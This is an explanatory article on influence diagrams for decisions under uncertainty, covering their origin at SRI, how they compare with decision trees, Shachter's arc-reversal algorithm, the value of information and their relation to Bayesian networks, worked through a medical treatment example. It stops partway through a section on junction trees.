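# Influence diagrams as a compact alternative to decision trees

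## From decision trees to Howard and Matheson's diagram, 1973 to 1984

An influence diagram is a graph that describes a decision under uncertainty. It has a node for each choice, each uncertain quantity, and the outcome's value to the decision maker. Arrows between the nodes, called arcs, show which quantities bear on which. The nodes also have tables of numbers, so a computer can work out the best choice from the same diagram that a layperson can read. Analysts at Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation in Menlo Park, California, devised the method in the 1970s. They worked in decision analysis, which breaks a hard choice into options, probabilities and preferences and computes which option is best on average. The field's usual tool was the decision tree, and the influence diagram began as a way to handle decisions whose trees were too big to draw.

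### A decision tree and its solution

A decision tree is a branching drawing that starts at a single point, the root, and spreads out to the right. It forks at two kinds of node. The branches at a decision node are the options open to the decision maker, and those at a chance node are the events that may happen, each with its probability. Every path from the root to a tip, or leaf, is a scenario, which is one complete sequence of choices and events. Each leaf is labeled with a utility, a number for how much the decision maker values ending up there.

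Shenoy (2009), in *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams*, works through a small medical example. A physician suspects that a patient has a disease, D. The disease can cause a pathological state, P, which can cause a symptom, S. The physician observes only whether the patient has the symptom before deciding on treatment, T. The disease affects 10% of patients. The pathological state occurs in 80% of patients with the disease and 15% of those without it. The symptom appears in 70% of patients in the pathological state and 20% of the others.

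Shenoy also assumes that D and S are conditionally independent given P, so a physician who already knew whether P was present would learn nothing more about the disease from the symptom. The utilities are as follows.

| | P and D | P without D | D without P | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The tree orders the variables S, T, P, D because the physician sees the symptom first, then chooses, and learns P and D later, if at all. The root forks on the symptom, and each of its two branches leads to a decision node. The four branches from the decision nodes each fork on P, and the resulting eight branches each fork on D. The tree therefore has 2 decision nodes, 13 chance nodes and 16 leaves, one for each scenario.

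The analyst solves the tree by working from the leaves back to the root. At each chance node, the analyst averages the branch values, weighted by their probabilities, and at each decision node keeps the largest value. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa called this "averaging out and folding back"; it is also called rollback. Suppose the patient has the symptom, the physician treats, and P is present. The disease then has probability 0.3721, so the node for D is worth 0.3721 × 10 + 0.6279 × 6 = 7.49. If P is absent, the corresponding average is 4.10. Given the symptom, P has probability 0.4894, so treating is worth 0.4894 × 7.49 + 0.5106 × 4.10 = 5.76.

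Not treating the same patient is worth 5.60, slightly less than treating, so the physician should treat. For a patient without the symptom, treatment is worth 4.42 and no treatment is worth 8.98. The symptom appears in 30.75% of patients, so the value at the root is 0.3075 × 5.7593 + 0.6925 × 8.9776 = 7.988. A policy is a rule that specifies a choice for each possible observation. The best policy here is to treat if and only if the patient has the symptom.

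The same figures give the value of observing the symptom before deciding. Without that observation, the physician's best choice is never to treat, which has an expected value of 7.94. Seeing the symptom first raises this by only 0.048.

### Why trees become a burden

Sixteen scenarios fit on a page, but each additional two-valued variable doubles the number. A problem with n such variables, all of which occur in every scenario, has 2^n scenarios, which is 1,024 for ten variables and about a million for twenty. Shenoy considers a tree for 50 variables computationally infeasible.

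Some of the growth comes from identical sub-trees, which an analyst can merge in a step known as coalescence. In the medical tree, the eight nodes for D form four identical pairs, because the utility does not depend on the symptom and D is independent of S given P. Merging each pair leaves four nodes, but this works only if D comes after P. The physician sees neither before choosing, so the problem does not determine which should come first. The tree format forces the analyst to pick an order, and a bad pick adds computation.

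Apart from its size, the tree needs probabilities that the problem does not supply, including the 0.4894 and 0.3721 in the rollback above. Medical experts find it easier to say how often a disease produces a symptom than how often people with the symptom have the disease, and the problem gives its probabilities in that causal direction. The tree starts with the symptom, so it needs probabilities in the opposite direction, from symptom to disease.

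The analyst makes the conversion with Bayes' theorem, first multiplying along the causal chain to get the probability of each combination. Disease, pathological state and symptom together have probability 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.056. The four combinations that include the symptom have a total probability of 0.3075, and the two of those that also include the pathological state total 0.1505. The probability of the pathological state given the symptom is therefore 0.1505 / 0.3075 = 0.4894, and the probability of the disease given both is 0.056 / 0.1505 = 0.3721. Shenoy counts 30 arithmetic operations for this preparation, one more than for the rollback.

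Analysts at the time often drew a second tree for the purpose and called it nature's tree. One of Howard's teaching problems, about a used-car buyer, is an example. The car is a "peach" with probability 0.8, in which case one of its ten systems has a defect, or a "lemon" with probability 0.2, in which case six do. A mechanic offers to test one system. Nature's tree runs from the type of car to the test result, and the chance of finding a defect is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. The buyer's decision tree puts the test result before the type of car, so it needs the chance that the car is a peach if the test finds a defect, which is 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4. Analysts had to transfer such numbers from one tree to the other. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, call these manipulations awkward and list the replacement of both trees with one drawing among the merits of their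 diagram.

### The Persian Gulf study and the dates

The influence diagram came out of work that SRI's Decision Analysis Group was doing in 1973 for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf. The analysts were trying to measure the value of the agency's information, to help judge whether intelligence work deserved more resources. Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006), in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, recall that the region offered too many scenarios for a conventional tree. At first the analysts wanted only to make the trees smaller by merging repeated parts, and to reduce the number of probabilities they had to assess. They then found that the diagrams also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to one another. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2011), in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence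 Diagrams*, credit Allen Miller with the graphical convention and Ronald Howard with the name.

Writers give different dates for the origin of influence diagrams, mostly because they are dating different things. The method was first used in 1973. *Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis*, a 1976 report to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) by Miller, Merkhofer, Howard, Matheson and Rice, gave an early full description. The standard statement is Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams*, a technical report with a 1981 copyright notice, although a handbook appendix of the same title gives the report's publication date as 1980.

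The paper then appeared in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, a two-volume collection that Howard and Matheson edited. Bibliographies commonly date the collection to 1984, but Howard and Matheson's own retrospective dates it to 1983. No journal published the paper until 2005, when *Decision Analysis* reprinted it. Horvitz (2005) explains in *From the Guest Editor* that readers had to hunt for the technical report until then. A citation to "Howard and Matheson" with any of these years therefore almost always refers to the same text.

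### What the diagram consists of

An influence diagram now has three kinds of node. A rectangular decision node represents a choice, an oval chance node represents an uncertain quantity, and a diamond-shaped value node represents the worth of the outcome. Howard and Matheson defined the diagram with only boxes and circles, and treated value as another chance variable. If an arc runs from one node to another, the first is a parent of the second.

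The meaning of an arc depends on the node it points to:

- An arc into a chance node is a conditional arc. The analyst states the probabilities of that quantity separately for each value of the node at the arc's tail.
- An arc into a decision node is an informational arc. The decision maker knows the value of the node at the tail when making the choice.
- An arc into a value node is a functional arc. The worth of the outcome is a function of the node at the tail.

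Conditional arcs often run from cause to effect, because people find causal probabilities easier to assess, but they don't have to. The joint probability of three quantities can be written as a product such as P(x, y, z) = P(x | y, z) × P(y | z) × P(z). There are six such products, one for each order of the quantities, and n! for n quantities. They are mathematically equivalent, but Howard and Matheson point out that they differ greatly in how easily a person can supply the numbers. Drawing the conditional arcs amounts to choosing among these products. The graph may not contain a cycle because if the probabilities of X depended on Y and those of Y on X, no order of factors would fit.

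Most uses of the diagram also assume no forgetting, which means that whoever makes a later decision remembers all earlier decisions and observations. Bielza and colleagues give the example of an oil prospector who decides whether to pay for a seismic test, sees the result, and then decides whether to drill. The analyst can leave out the arc from the test decision to the drilling decision because the prospector will remember having ordered the test.

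Howard and Matheson did not include this assumption in the definition. They allowed diagrams in which several decision makers share the same background knowledge but observe different things, and such a diagram may have no corresponding decision tree. To guarantee that a tree exists, they required the decisions to come in a definite order, with direct arrows to each decision from every earlier decision and from everything known when those earlier decisions were made.

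An analyst can fill in the diagram in three stages, which Howard and Matheson call relation, function and number. At the level of relation, the analyst draws only the graph, showing, for example, that income depends on age and education and that education depends on age. At the level of function, the analyst chooses the form of each dependence, such as a distribution of income for each combination of age and education. At the level of number, the analyst assigns the probabilities. Different people can do different stages. An executive may know that sales depend on price and leave the probabilities to someone else. This division of labour was a large part of the appeal, since Howard and Matheson wanted a description that both computers and people without mathematical training could use.

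### The medical problem as a diagram

Shenoy's problem becomes a graph with five nodes and six arcs. Three arcs form a chain from D to P to S to T, and the other three run from D, P and T to the value node.

| Node | Kind | Parents | Numbers behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease (D) | chance | none | present 0.10 |
| Pathological state (P) | chance | D | present 0.80 with the disease, 0.15 without |
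| Symptom (S) | chance | P | present 0.70 with the state, 0.20 without |
| Treatment (T) | decision | S | none; the options are to treat or not |
| Utility | value | T, P, D | the eight utilities given earlier |

All of these numbers come directly from the problem statement, without Bayes' theorem. With the probabilities of absence included, the diagram holds 10 probabilities and 8 utilities. The full tree has 26 probabilities and 16 utilities, and merging the repeated sub-trees reduces these to 18 and 8. On a problem this small, the diagram is only modestly smaller than the merged tree.

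The diagram still requires work with Bayes' theorem. Disease and pathological state are upstream of the treatment decision, but the physician does not know them when she chooses. Howard and Matheson note that the analyst must reverse some arcs in such a diagram before converting it into a tree, which means computing the same backward probabilities as before. The gain is that the analyst can write the problem down first, then either leave the conversion to a routine procedure or use Shachter's later algorithm, which solves the diagram without a tree.

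Howard and Matheson's own extended example is about regulating a toxic chemical. In the version outlined in *Influence Diagrams*, a set of seminar slides by Alaluusua (2020), a regulator can permit the chemical at no cost, restrict it at a cost of $1 million, or ban it at a cost of $5 million, and is unsure how much of it people are exposed to and how active it is. Small changes to the diagram make it possible to calculate the value of information. Adding an arc from human exposure to the regulator's decision represents a regulator who knows the exposure in advance. The resulting rise in expected value is the expected value of perfect information, the most that knowing the exposure could be worth paying for. A laboratory test of the chemical's activity is fallible, so it is added as a chance node between the activity and the decision, and the same comparison gives the expected value of sample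 information. The 0.048 that the physician gains from the symptom is also a value of this kind, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's question in 1973 was likewise about the value of information.

### Where the compactness comes from

The large savings come from missing arcs. An arc from A to B means only that B may depend on A, but an analyst who leaves it out is making a definite claim. Howard and Matheson observe that adding a conditional arc never makes the diagram false, provided it creates no cycle, whereas deleting one may introduce an error.

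The claim has an exact form. For a chance node X, let N(X) be all the other nodes that one cannot reach from X by following arcs forward, and let pa(X) be its parents, which are among them. The diagram then implies

P(X | N(X)) = P(X | pa(X)).

Once the parents are known, nothing else in N(X) changes the probabilities of X. Because of this conditional independence, the table for X needs only one line for each combination of the parents' values. In the medical diagram no arc runs from D to S, so the symptom's table has two lines instead of four. If the disease could also produce the symptom by another route, the diagram would need an arc from D to S and the table would double in size.

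Saving two lines matters little, but the saving grows quickly with the number of variables. Fifty two-valued chance variables have 2^50 joint outcomes, about 10^15, and without any independence the analyst would need a probability for practically every one. If no variable has more than three parents, each table has at most 2^3 = 8 lines, and each line needs only one number because its two probabilities sum to 1. The whole model then needs at most 50 × 8 = 400 probabilities, which a team of experts could plausibly supply in a few weeks. A tree for the same variables, with the same independences, would still have to set out the scenarios one by one, except where the analyst found sub-trees to merge.

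A diagram with an arc between every pair of chance nodes needs as many numbers as a complete list of the joint outcomes. With 50 binary variables, the first needs 1 number, the second 2, the third 4, and the last 2^49, for a total of 2^50 − 1. When the analyst knows that most variables do not depend directly on most others, they can leave out arcs and shorten the description. If the analyst is wrong about this, the shorter description gives wrong probabilities.

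A value node's table also grows exponentially with the number of parents. The physician's utility has three two-valued parents and so 2^3 = 8 entries; with twenty such parents it would have about a million. If the utility is a sum of separate parts, each part can have its own value node, which can reduce the number of entries. Bielza and colleagues do this for the oil prospector by separating the cost of the test from the returns on drilling. Five value nodes with four two-valued parents each have only 5 × 16 = 80 entries in total. The utility can't be split this way if it depends on all twenty parents in combination.

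A decision node needs no table when the problem is specified, but its solution is a policy table with an entry for each combination of things the decision maker may have observed. Under the no-forgetting assumption, that table gets longer at every later decision. A physician who has seen the results of twenty yes-or-no tests may need a policy with about a million entries, even if few arcs connect the tests.

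## Shachter's algorithm for solving the diagram directly, 1983 to 1990

At first, analysts used influence diagrams to describe decisions but not to solve them. To solve a decision, they converted the diagram to a decision tree and rolled back the tree, which lost much of the diagram's compactness. Qi and Poole note in *A New Method for Influence Diagram Evaluation* that the tree has a level for every variable in the diagram.

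Scott Olmsted proposed solving the diagram directly in his 1983 Stanford thesis, *On Representing and Solving Decision Problems*. Ross Shachter, also at Stanford, developed the idea into a complete algorithm, which he published in 1986 in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*. The algorithm finds the best policy for any well-formed diagram without building a decision tree. Shenoy credits Olmsted with the technique and Shachter with giving it a sound mathematical basis.

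A diagram is well-formed, or regular, if it has no cycles, its decisions come in a definite order with no forgetting, and it has a value node with no outgoing arcs. The algorithm deletes the other nodes one at a time without changing the best expected utility. When only the value node is left, it holds that utility as a single number.

### Arc reversal and the conversion to a tree

Shachter writes in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* that many analysts still build a diagram and then solve it as a tree. The conversion is immediate unless the diagram has a non-sequential arc, his term for an arc from a quantity that the decision maker learns later, or never, to one that she learns earlier. In his example, a holidaymaker sees a weather forecast before choosing an activity. The arc runs from the weather to the forecast, but the tree has to start with the forecast, so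 the analyst must first reverse the arc. The medical problem has a non-sequential arc from the pathological state P to the symptom S.

Arc reversal does this with Bayes' theorem. Suppose an arc runs from chance node X to chance node Y. Let b stand for the parents that the two nodes share, a for the other parents of X, and c for the other parents of Y apart from X itself. The new tables are

P(y | a, b, c) = Σₓ P(x | a, b) × P(y | x, b, c)

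P(x | y, a, b, c) = P(x | a, b) × P(y | x, b, c) / P(y | a, b, c).

Each node has inherited the other's parents, so both now have a, b and c among their parents. Bayes' theorem needs both quantities to be conditioned on the same state of information, as Shachter explains in *Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* (2013), the online reissue of a 1980s paper.

The arc from X to Y can be reversed only if no other directed path leads from X to Y. If arcs also ran from X to Z and from Z to Y, the reversed arc would create a cycle from Y to X to Z and back to Y.

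If a diagram has non-sequential arcs, at least one of them is reversible, so an analyst can reverse them one after another until none is left. The resulting tree depends on which arcs the analyst reverses. In the medical problem, reversing the arc from P to S makes the disease D a parent of S. The new arc from D to S is also non-sequential, and reversing it gives a tree in the order S, T, D, P, whose sub-trees do not merge. If the analyst first reverses the arc from D to P, which the conversion does not require, the result is the smaller tree in the order S, T, P, D.

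### Removing nodes

The algorithm combines arc reversal with three ways of deleting a node. In the formulas below, f is the function stored in the value node.

A **barren node** is a decision node or unobserved chance node with no outgoing arcs. The algorithm can remove it because nothing else in the diagram depends on it and, for a chance node, the probabilities in each row of its table sum to 1. Removing it may make one of its parents barren.

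**Chance node removal.** If the value node is the only child of chance node X, the algorithm averages X out. With a for the parents of X alone, b for the parents that X shares with the value node, and c for the value node's remaining parents, the new function is

f′(a, b, c) = Σₓ P(x | a, b) × f(x, b, c).

The value node inherits the parents of X. This is the averaging step of rollback, done for a whole table at once.

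**Decision node removal.** Decision node T can go when the value node is its only child and every other parent of the value node is also a parent of T. With b for those other parents, the algorithm computes

f′(b) = maxₜ f(t, b)

and records the option that achieves the maximum for each b. That record is the policy for T. The condition on parents stops the decision maker from using information she lacks. If f still depended on the pathological state, for example, taking the larger value separately for "present" and "absent" would amount to letting the physician see it. A parent of T that is not a parent of the value node has no effect on the choice, and may become barren once T has gone.

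### The loop and why it ends

The algorithm repeats the following steps until only the value node remains:

1. If there is a barren node, remove it.
2. Otherwise, if the latest remaining decision meets the condition for removal, remove it and record its policy.
3. Otherwise, pick a chance node that the decision maker does not observe before that decision. Reverse its arcs to other chance nodes, then average it out.

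When no decisions are left, step 3 applies to any remaining chance node.

The loop cannot fail, because step 3 can reverse every arc it needs to and every decision eventually qualifies for removal. Since the diagram has no cycles, the children of any chance node can be listed with ancestors before descendants. The arc from the node to the first child on the list is then the only path between them, because any other path would pass through another child that is an ancestor of the first. The algorithm can therefore reverse that arc, and the same argument applies to the next.

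Once the algorithm has removed every chance node that is unobserved at the latest decision, the value node's remaining parents are that decision and nodes whose values are known when it is made. Under no forgetting, those nodes are all parents of the decision, so the algorithm can remove the decision next. Each pass removes a node and adds none, so the algorithm eventually reduces any finite diagram to its value node.

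The 1986 version assumes one value node. *Dynamic programming and influence diagrams* (Tatman and Shachter, 1990) extended the method to diagrams in which a "super value node" combines several others, typically by adding them. The algorithm can merge value nodes i and j by replacing them with f_i + f_j, but it should delay this as long as possible. When a utility with twenty two-valued parents is split into five value nodes, as described earlier, averaging out one parent affects only 16 entries. Adding the nodes at the start would recreate the full table of about a million entries.

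### The medical problem, step by step

In Shenoy's problem, the physician learns neither D nor P before choosing the treatment T, so both must come before T in the order, and T must come before S. Shenoy uses the order D, P, T, S.

D has arcs to P and to the value node, so the algorithm starts by reversing the arc from D to P. Multiplying the tables for D and P gives four joint probabilities. Their row totals form the new table for P, and dividing each joint probability by its row total gives the new table for D.

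| | With disease | Without disease | Total | Chance of disease given this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P present | 0.080 | 0.135 | 0.215 | 0.3721 |
| P absent | 0.020 | 0.765 | 0.785 | 0.0255 |

The value node is now D's only child. Averaging over D uses the same sums as the rollback and leaves four utilities.

| | P present | P absent |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 7.4884 | 4.1019 |
| Do not treat | 1.2558 | 9.7707 |

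P still has an arc to S, and reversing it works the same way.

| | P present | P absent | Total | Chance of P given this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 0.1505 | 0.1570 | 0.3075 | 0.4894 |
| No symptom | 0.0645 | 0.6280 | 0.6925 | 0.0931 |

Averaging out P makes the symptom S a parent of the value node. That node's table then depends only on S and the treatment T, so T can be removed.

| | Treat | Do not treat | Policy |
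|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 5.7593 | 5.6033 | treat |
| No symptom | 4.4173 | 8.9776 | do not treat |

The algorithm keeps the larger number in each row and records the corresponding choice, which is to treat if and only if the symptom appears. The last step averages out S, weighting the two larger numbers by 0.3075 and 0.6925. The result is 7.988, and both the result and the policy match the tree's.

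### Operation counts and needless divisions

Shenoy counts 59 arithmetic operations for the tree, with its repeated sub-trees merged, and 49 for arc reversal.

| Stage | Tree | Arc reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the probabilities | 30 | 20 |
| Averaging over D | 12 | 12 |
| Averaging over P | 12 | 12 |
| Choosing T | 2 | 2 |
| Averaging over S | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 59 | 49 |

All ten saved operations are in the first row. To prepare the tree, the analyst computes the joint probabilities of all three chance variables with 12 multiplications, then the conditional probabilities with 10 divisions and 8 additions or subtractions. Each arc reversal handles only two variables and takes 4 multiplications, 2 additions and 4 divisions. Two reversals therefore save 4 multiplications, 4 additions or subtractions and 2 divisions.

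The comparison slightly overstates the tree's disadvantage, because Shenoy deliberately prepares its probabilities by brute force. An analyst who noticed that D and S are independent given P could fill them in with the same 20 operations. The diagram's advantage is that a program can find this shortcut from the missing arc, without an analyst's help. The shortcut saves far more work on larger problems. For a chain of twenty two-valued quantities, 19 reversals take 190 operations, whereas the joint table alone has over a million entries.

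Shenoy also criticises arc reversal for dividing unnecessarily. The algorithm divides 0.1505 by 0.3075 to get the probability of P given the symptom, then multiplies by 0.3075 again at the last step. It divides only because every intermediate diagram must have proper conditional probabilities in its chance nodes. The divisions don't affect the choice, since dividing the values of both options by the same positive number leaves the larger one larger.

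His remedy is a different representation, the valuation network, which does not require conditional probabilities. Its solution method, the fusion algorithm, multiplies tables together and sums or maximises without normalising them. In the medical problem, the joint probabilities of D and P can be multiplied straight into the utilities. Summing over D gives 0.080 × 10 + 0.135 × 6 = 1.61 for treating with P present and 3.22 for treating with P absent. The figures for not treating are 0.27 and 7.67. Weighting these by the chance of the symptom gives

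- with the symptom, 0.7 × 1.61 + 0.2 × 3.22 = 1.771 for treating and 0.7 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 7.67 = 1.723 for not treating;
- without it, 0.3 × 1.61 + 0.8 × 3.22 = 3.059 for treating and 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.8 × 7.67 = 6.217 for not treating.

The policy is the same, and the two larger numbers add up to 7.988. By Shenoy's way of counting, this takes 31 operations.

Shachter and Ndilikilikesha (2013), in *Using Potential Influence Diagrams for Probabilistic Inference and Decision Making*, a 1990s paper reissued online, accept that methods without divisions are faster only by a constant factor. The work still grows at the same rate as the problem gets bigger. Skipping the divisions also makes the intermediate numbers harder to interpret. A physician can make sense of a 49% chance of the pathological state given the symptom, but not of 1.771 until it is divided by 0.3075.

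### The value of information

As in the regulator's problem, an analyst can calculate the value of information by adding or deleting an informational arc and solving the diagram again. For the physician's problem, the tables above already contain most of the numbers needed for this calculation.

Suppose the physician cannot see the symptom. Without the arc from S to T, S is barren and disappears with no arithmetic at all. The table left after averaging out D then gives

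- treat: 0.215 × 7.4884 + 0.785 × 4.1019 = 4.830
- do not treat: 0.215 × 1.2558 + 0.785 × 9.7707 = 7.940.

The best she can do without seeing the symptom is 7.940, so seeing it is worth 7.988 − 7.940 = 0.048. This value is small because seeing the symptom changes her choice only for the 30.75% of patients who have it, and for them treatment is better by only 0.156.

Suppose she could learn P before choosing. Decision analysts call this perfect information clairvoyance. An arc from P to T lets her take the better option in each column of the same table, so she treats when P is present and not otherwise. This gives 0.215 × 7.4884 + 0.785 × 9.7707 = 9.280, which is 1.340 more than with no information and 1.292 more than with the symptom alone. No test that bears only on P can be worth more than clairvoyance.

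Knowing for certain whether the patient has the disease would be worth less. The physician would treat the 10% who have it, for an average of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 9.6, and leave the others untreated, for an average of 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × 10 = 8.8. The total is 0.1 × 9.6 + 0.9 × 8.8 = 8.880. A hospital should prefer a perfect test for the pathological state to a perfect test for the disease if they cost the same.

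Some arcs of this kind are impossible because they would create a cycle. An oil prospector cannot know the cost of drilling before deciding whether to drill, because the cost depends partly on that decision. Shachter splits the cost node in two. One new node holds what drilling would cost if she went ahead, which her choice does not affect. The other computes the actual cost from that figure and the decision. An arc from the first node to the decision creates no cycle, so the analyst can calculate the value of knowing the figure in advance.

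### Why a compact diagram can be expensive to solve

The size of a diagram is a poor guide to the work of solving it. Suppose a diagram contains a disease and twenty yes-or-no tests, with an arc from the disease to each test and no arcs between tests. It needs 41 probabilities, one for the disease and two for each test. If the physician sees none of the results before deciding on treatment, all twenty tests are barren, and the algorithm can remove them without any calculation.

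If she sees all twenty test results, the algorithm has to reverse twenty arcs before it can average out the disease. The first reversal makes the first test a parent of the disease. In the second reversal, the second test also becomes a parent of the disease and inherits the first test as its own parent. This continues until the last test has nineteen parents and a table of 2^19 lines, and the disease has twenty parents and a table of 2^20, or 1,048,576, lines. The tests are independent given the disease, but the diagram no longer shows this.

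The order of removal also affects the amount of computation. In the medical problem, P can also be removed before D. The answer is still 7.988, but the first reversal now makes D a parent of S, and averaging out P leaves a value table with eight entries instead of four. By Shenoy's method of counting, this order takes 71 operations instead of 49. The rules of the loop allow both orders, so a program needs an additional rule of thumb to choose a good one.

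A better order cannot shorten a policy that is inherently long. If the treatment policy needs a row for every combination of the twenty test results, any method that writes it out row by row must produce all 2^20 rows. Jensen and Nielsen (2011), in *Probabilistic Decision Graphs for Optimization under Uncertainty*, warn that solution methods for influence diagrams "can scale rather badly" as the sequence of decisions gets longer.

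Sometimes most of the rows are redundant. If the twenty tests have identical error rates, only the number of positive results matters, and 21 rows are enough. The graph does not show this, because it depends on the numbers in the tables. Other observations are irrelevant because of the graph's structure. In a Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the current state and action, a decision maker who can see the current state gains nothing from remembering earlier ones. Shachter's later Bayes-Ball algorithm finds such irrelevant observations from the arcs alone, so a program can drop them before building tables.

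## Influence diagrams and Bayesian networks, 1982 to 2026

In the 1980s computer scientists developed the Bayesian network, or belief network, a close relative of the influence diagram. They wanted programs that could calculate probabilities from evidence, such as the probability of a disease given a patient's symptoms, whether or not anyone had a decision to make. Judea Pearl of the University of California, Los Angeles, published an early algorithm for tree-shaped networks in 1982. Many later methods for solving influence diagrams came from research on Bayesian networks.

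### One term per node

A Bayesian network is a directed graph without cycles that has only chance nodes, each with a table of probabilities given its parents. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete outcome:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa(x₁)) × P(x₂ | pa(x₂)) × … × P(xₙ | pa(xₙ)),

where pa(xⱼ) stands for the values of Xⱼ's parents. An influence diagram with chance nodes only is the same object, as Shachter notes in *Evidence Absorption and Propagation Through Evidence Reversals* (2013), another online reissue of a 1980s paper. Without the treatment and the utility, for example, the physician's diagram is a Bayesian network with P(d, p, s) = P(d) × P(p | d) × P(s | p).

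Adding decision and value nodes makes it an influence diagram. A decision node has no probabilities of its own, so the diagram has no joint distribution until someone fixes a policy for every decision. Each policy then acts as a table of ones and zeros, and the diagram is a Bayesian network again. Lauritzen and Nilsson, in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (2001), write the joint distribution as the product of all the chance tables and all the policies. For the physician this is

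P(d, p, s, t) = P(d) × P(p | d) × P(s | p) × δ(t | s),

where δ(t | s) is 1 if the policy prescribes t after observing s, and 0 otherwise.

The physician has four possible policies, so her diagram stands for four Bayesian networks. She can try all four, but a physician who sees the results of twenty yes-or-no tests has 2^1,048,576 possible policies.

### The argument over influence

Writers disagree about how much Bayesian networks owe to influence diagrams. Shachter notes that people usually credit Sewall Wright (1921, 1934) and I. J. Good (1961) with using directed graphs to factorise a joint distribution. In his view, decision analysts were the first to describe the method fully, in the 1976 DARPA report and Howard and Matheson's paper, and computer scientists and statisticians noticed it later through work by Pearl and others.

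Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, lists four useful features of graphical models: modular probabilities, systematic ways to build the graph, explicit independencies, and efficient inference. He argues that the original influence diagrams lacked a formal foundation for these features and so had "only mild influence on automated reasoning research". Bayesian networks became the focus because their inventors defined them by these features from the start.

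Boutilier (2005), in *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, reaches nearly the opposite verdict, finding that Howard and Matheson's paper had a "substantial impact" on AI research, both by providing a model of decisions under uncertainty and in less direct ways. Horvitz, who edited the special issue, also calls the diagram a landmark and says AI researchers have used it to study causation and build automated decision systems.

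The three positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different subjects. Shachter is talking about who first described the factorisation, Pearl about automated reasoning, and Boutilier about AI research more broadly, including decisions. Pearl's claim about inference is well supported, since the direct solution method came only later, but that doesn't affect Shachter's claim about the factorisation.

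AI and decision analysis were converging by the late 1980s. Shachter showed that arc reversal, Pearl's message passing and a method by Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter are the same algorithm when no node has more than one parent. By 1995, *Decision Analytic Networks in Artificial Intelligence* described influence diagrams as common ground that researchers in both fields had recently discovered.

### Solving a diagram with a Bayesian network program

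Cooper, in *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (1988), showed how to solve an influence diagram with any Bayesian network algorithm. His method turns the decision nodes into chance nodes and the value node into a chance node V with two values, true and false. It then rescales the utilities to lie between 0 and 1, so that they can serve as probabilities that V is true:

P(V = true | parents) = (v + k₂) / k₁,

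where v is the original utility, k₁ is the largest utility minus the smallest, and k₂ is minus the smallest.

His example has a chain of three true-or-false quantities, A → B → C, which could represent a disease, a bodily state and a finding. A is true with probability 0.4. B is true with probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.1 if not, and C is true with probability 0.7 if B is true and 0.2 if not. The decision maker sees C, then picks one of two actions. The utility depends on the action and A. The utilities run from −3 to 7, so k₁ = 10 and k₂ = 3.

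| | Utility if A is true | Utility if A is false | Rescaled, A true | Rescaled, A false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Action 2 | −3 | 7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose C turns out to be true. The chance of that is 0.60 if A is true and 0.25 if A is false, so A now has probability 0.24 / 0.39 = 0.615. The program sets the decision to each action in turn and computes the probability that V is true:

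- action 1: 0.615 × 0.7 + 0.385 × 0.2 = 0.508
- action 2: 0.615 × 0.0 + 0.385 × 1.0 = 0.385

Action 1 is better. Undoing the rescaling gives it an expected utility of 10 × 0.508 − 3 = 2.08, which Cooper rounds to 2.1. Action 2 has an expected utility of 0.85, so the rescaling did not change the ranking.

The conversion also allows the use of approximate algorithms. Some of these compute upper and lower bounds on a probability and tighten them as they run. A program can stop as soon as the lower bound for one action is above the upper bounds for all the others, without finding the exact utilities. The method is less attractive with several decisions, because Cooper's formula then calls itself once for each later decision and in effect builds and solves a decision tree, unless the program stores intermediate results.

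### Which observations a decision needs

Shachter (2013), in *Bayes-Ball*, the online reissue of a 1998 paper, sets out the rules of his test for irrelevant observations. The analyst imagines a ball that starts at the quantity of interest and moves along the arcs, in either direction, by these rules:

| The ball arrives from | At an unobserved chance node | At an observed node |
|---|---|---|
| a child | it goes to all parents and all children | it stops |
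| a parent | it goes to all children | it goes back to all parents |

If an unobserved node is a fixed function of its parents, the ball only passes through it, from child to parents or from parent to children. An observed node that the ball never reaches is irrelevant to the quantity of interest. The ball needs to cross each arc at most once in each direction, so the running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

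To find which observations a decision requires, the analyst counts the decision and its parents as observed and starts the ball at the value nodes that the decision can affect. In the physician's problem, the ball travels from the utility to the pathological state P and then to the symptom, so she needs the symptom. If she could also see P, the ball would stop there when it came from the utility, and would only go back to the disease D when it came from D. She could ignore the symptom because the ball would never reach it.

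When there are several decisions, the analyst tests the latest first, deletes the arcs that decision does not need, and works backwards through the earlier ones. Shachter's previous algorithm took time proportional to the size of the graph multiplied by the number of decisions, while Bayes-Ball takes time proportional to the size of the graph alone.

The test may keep an observation that the probabilities make useless. In Shachter's example, a player wins a prize if two fair coins match. Seeing one coin does not change the chance of winning, but the graph has an arc from each coin to the prize, so the ball reaches both. If the coins were biased, seeing one would change that chance, but the graph would be the same.

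### Junction trees

The junction tree method also came from Bayesian networks. It groups the variables into overlapping clusters, arranges the clusters in a tree, and passes tables of numbers between neighbouring clusters. Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer adapted it to influence diagrams in 1994.

In Lauritzen and Nilsson's version, the program builds the tree as follows:

1. Link every pair of nodes that share a child, then remove the arrowheads and the value nodes.
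2. Add links until every loop of four or more nodes has a shortcut across it.
3. Make a cluster of each largest possible group of nodes that all have links to one another, and join the clusters so that those containing any given variable are connected.

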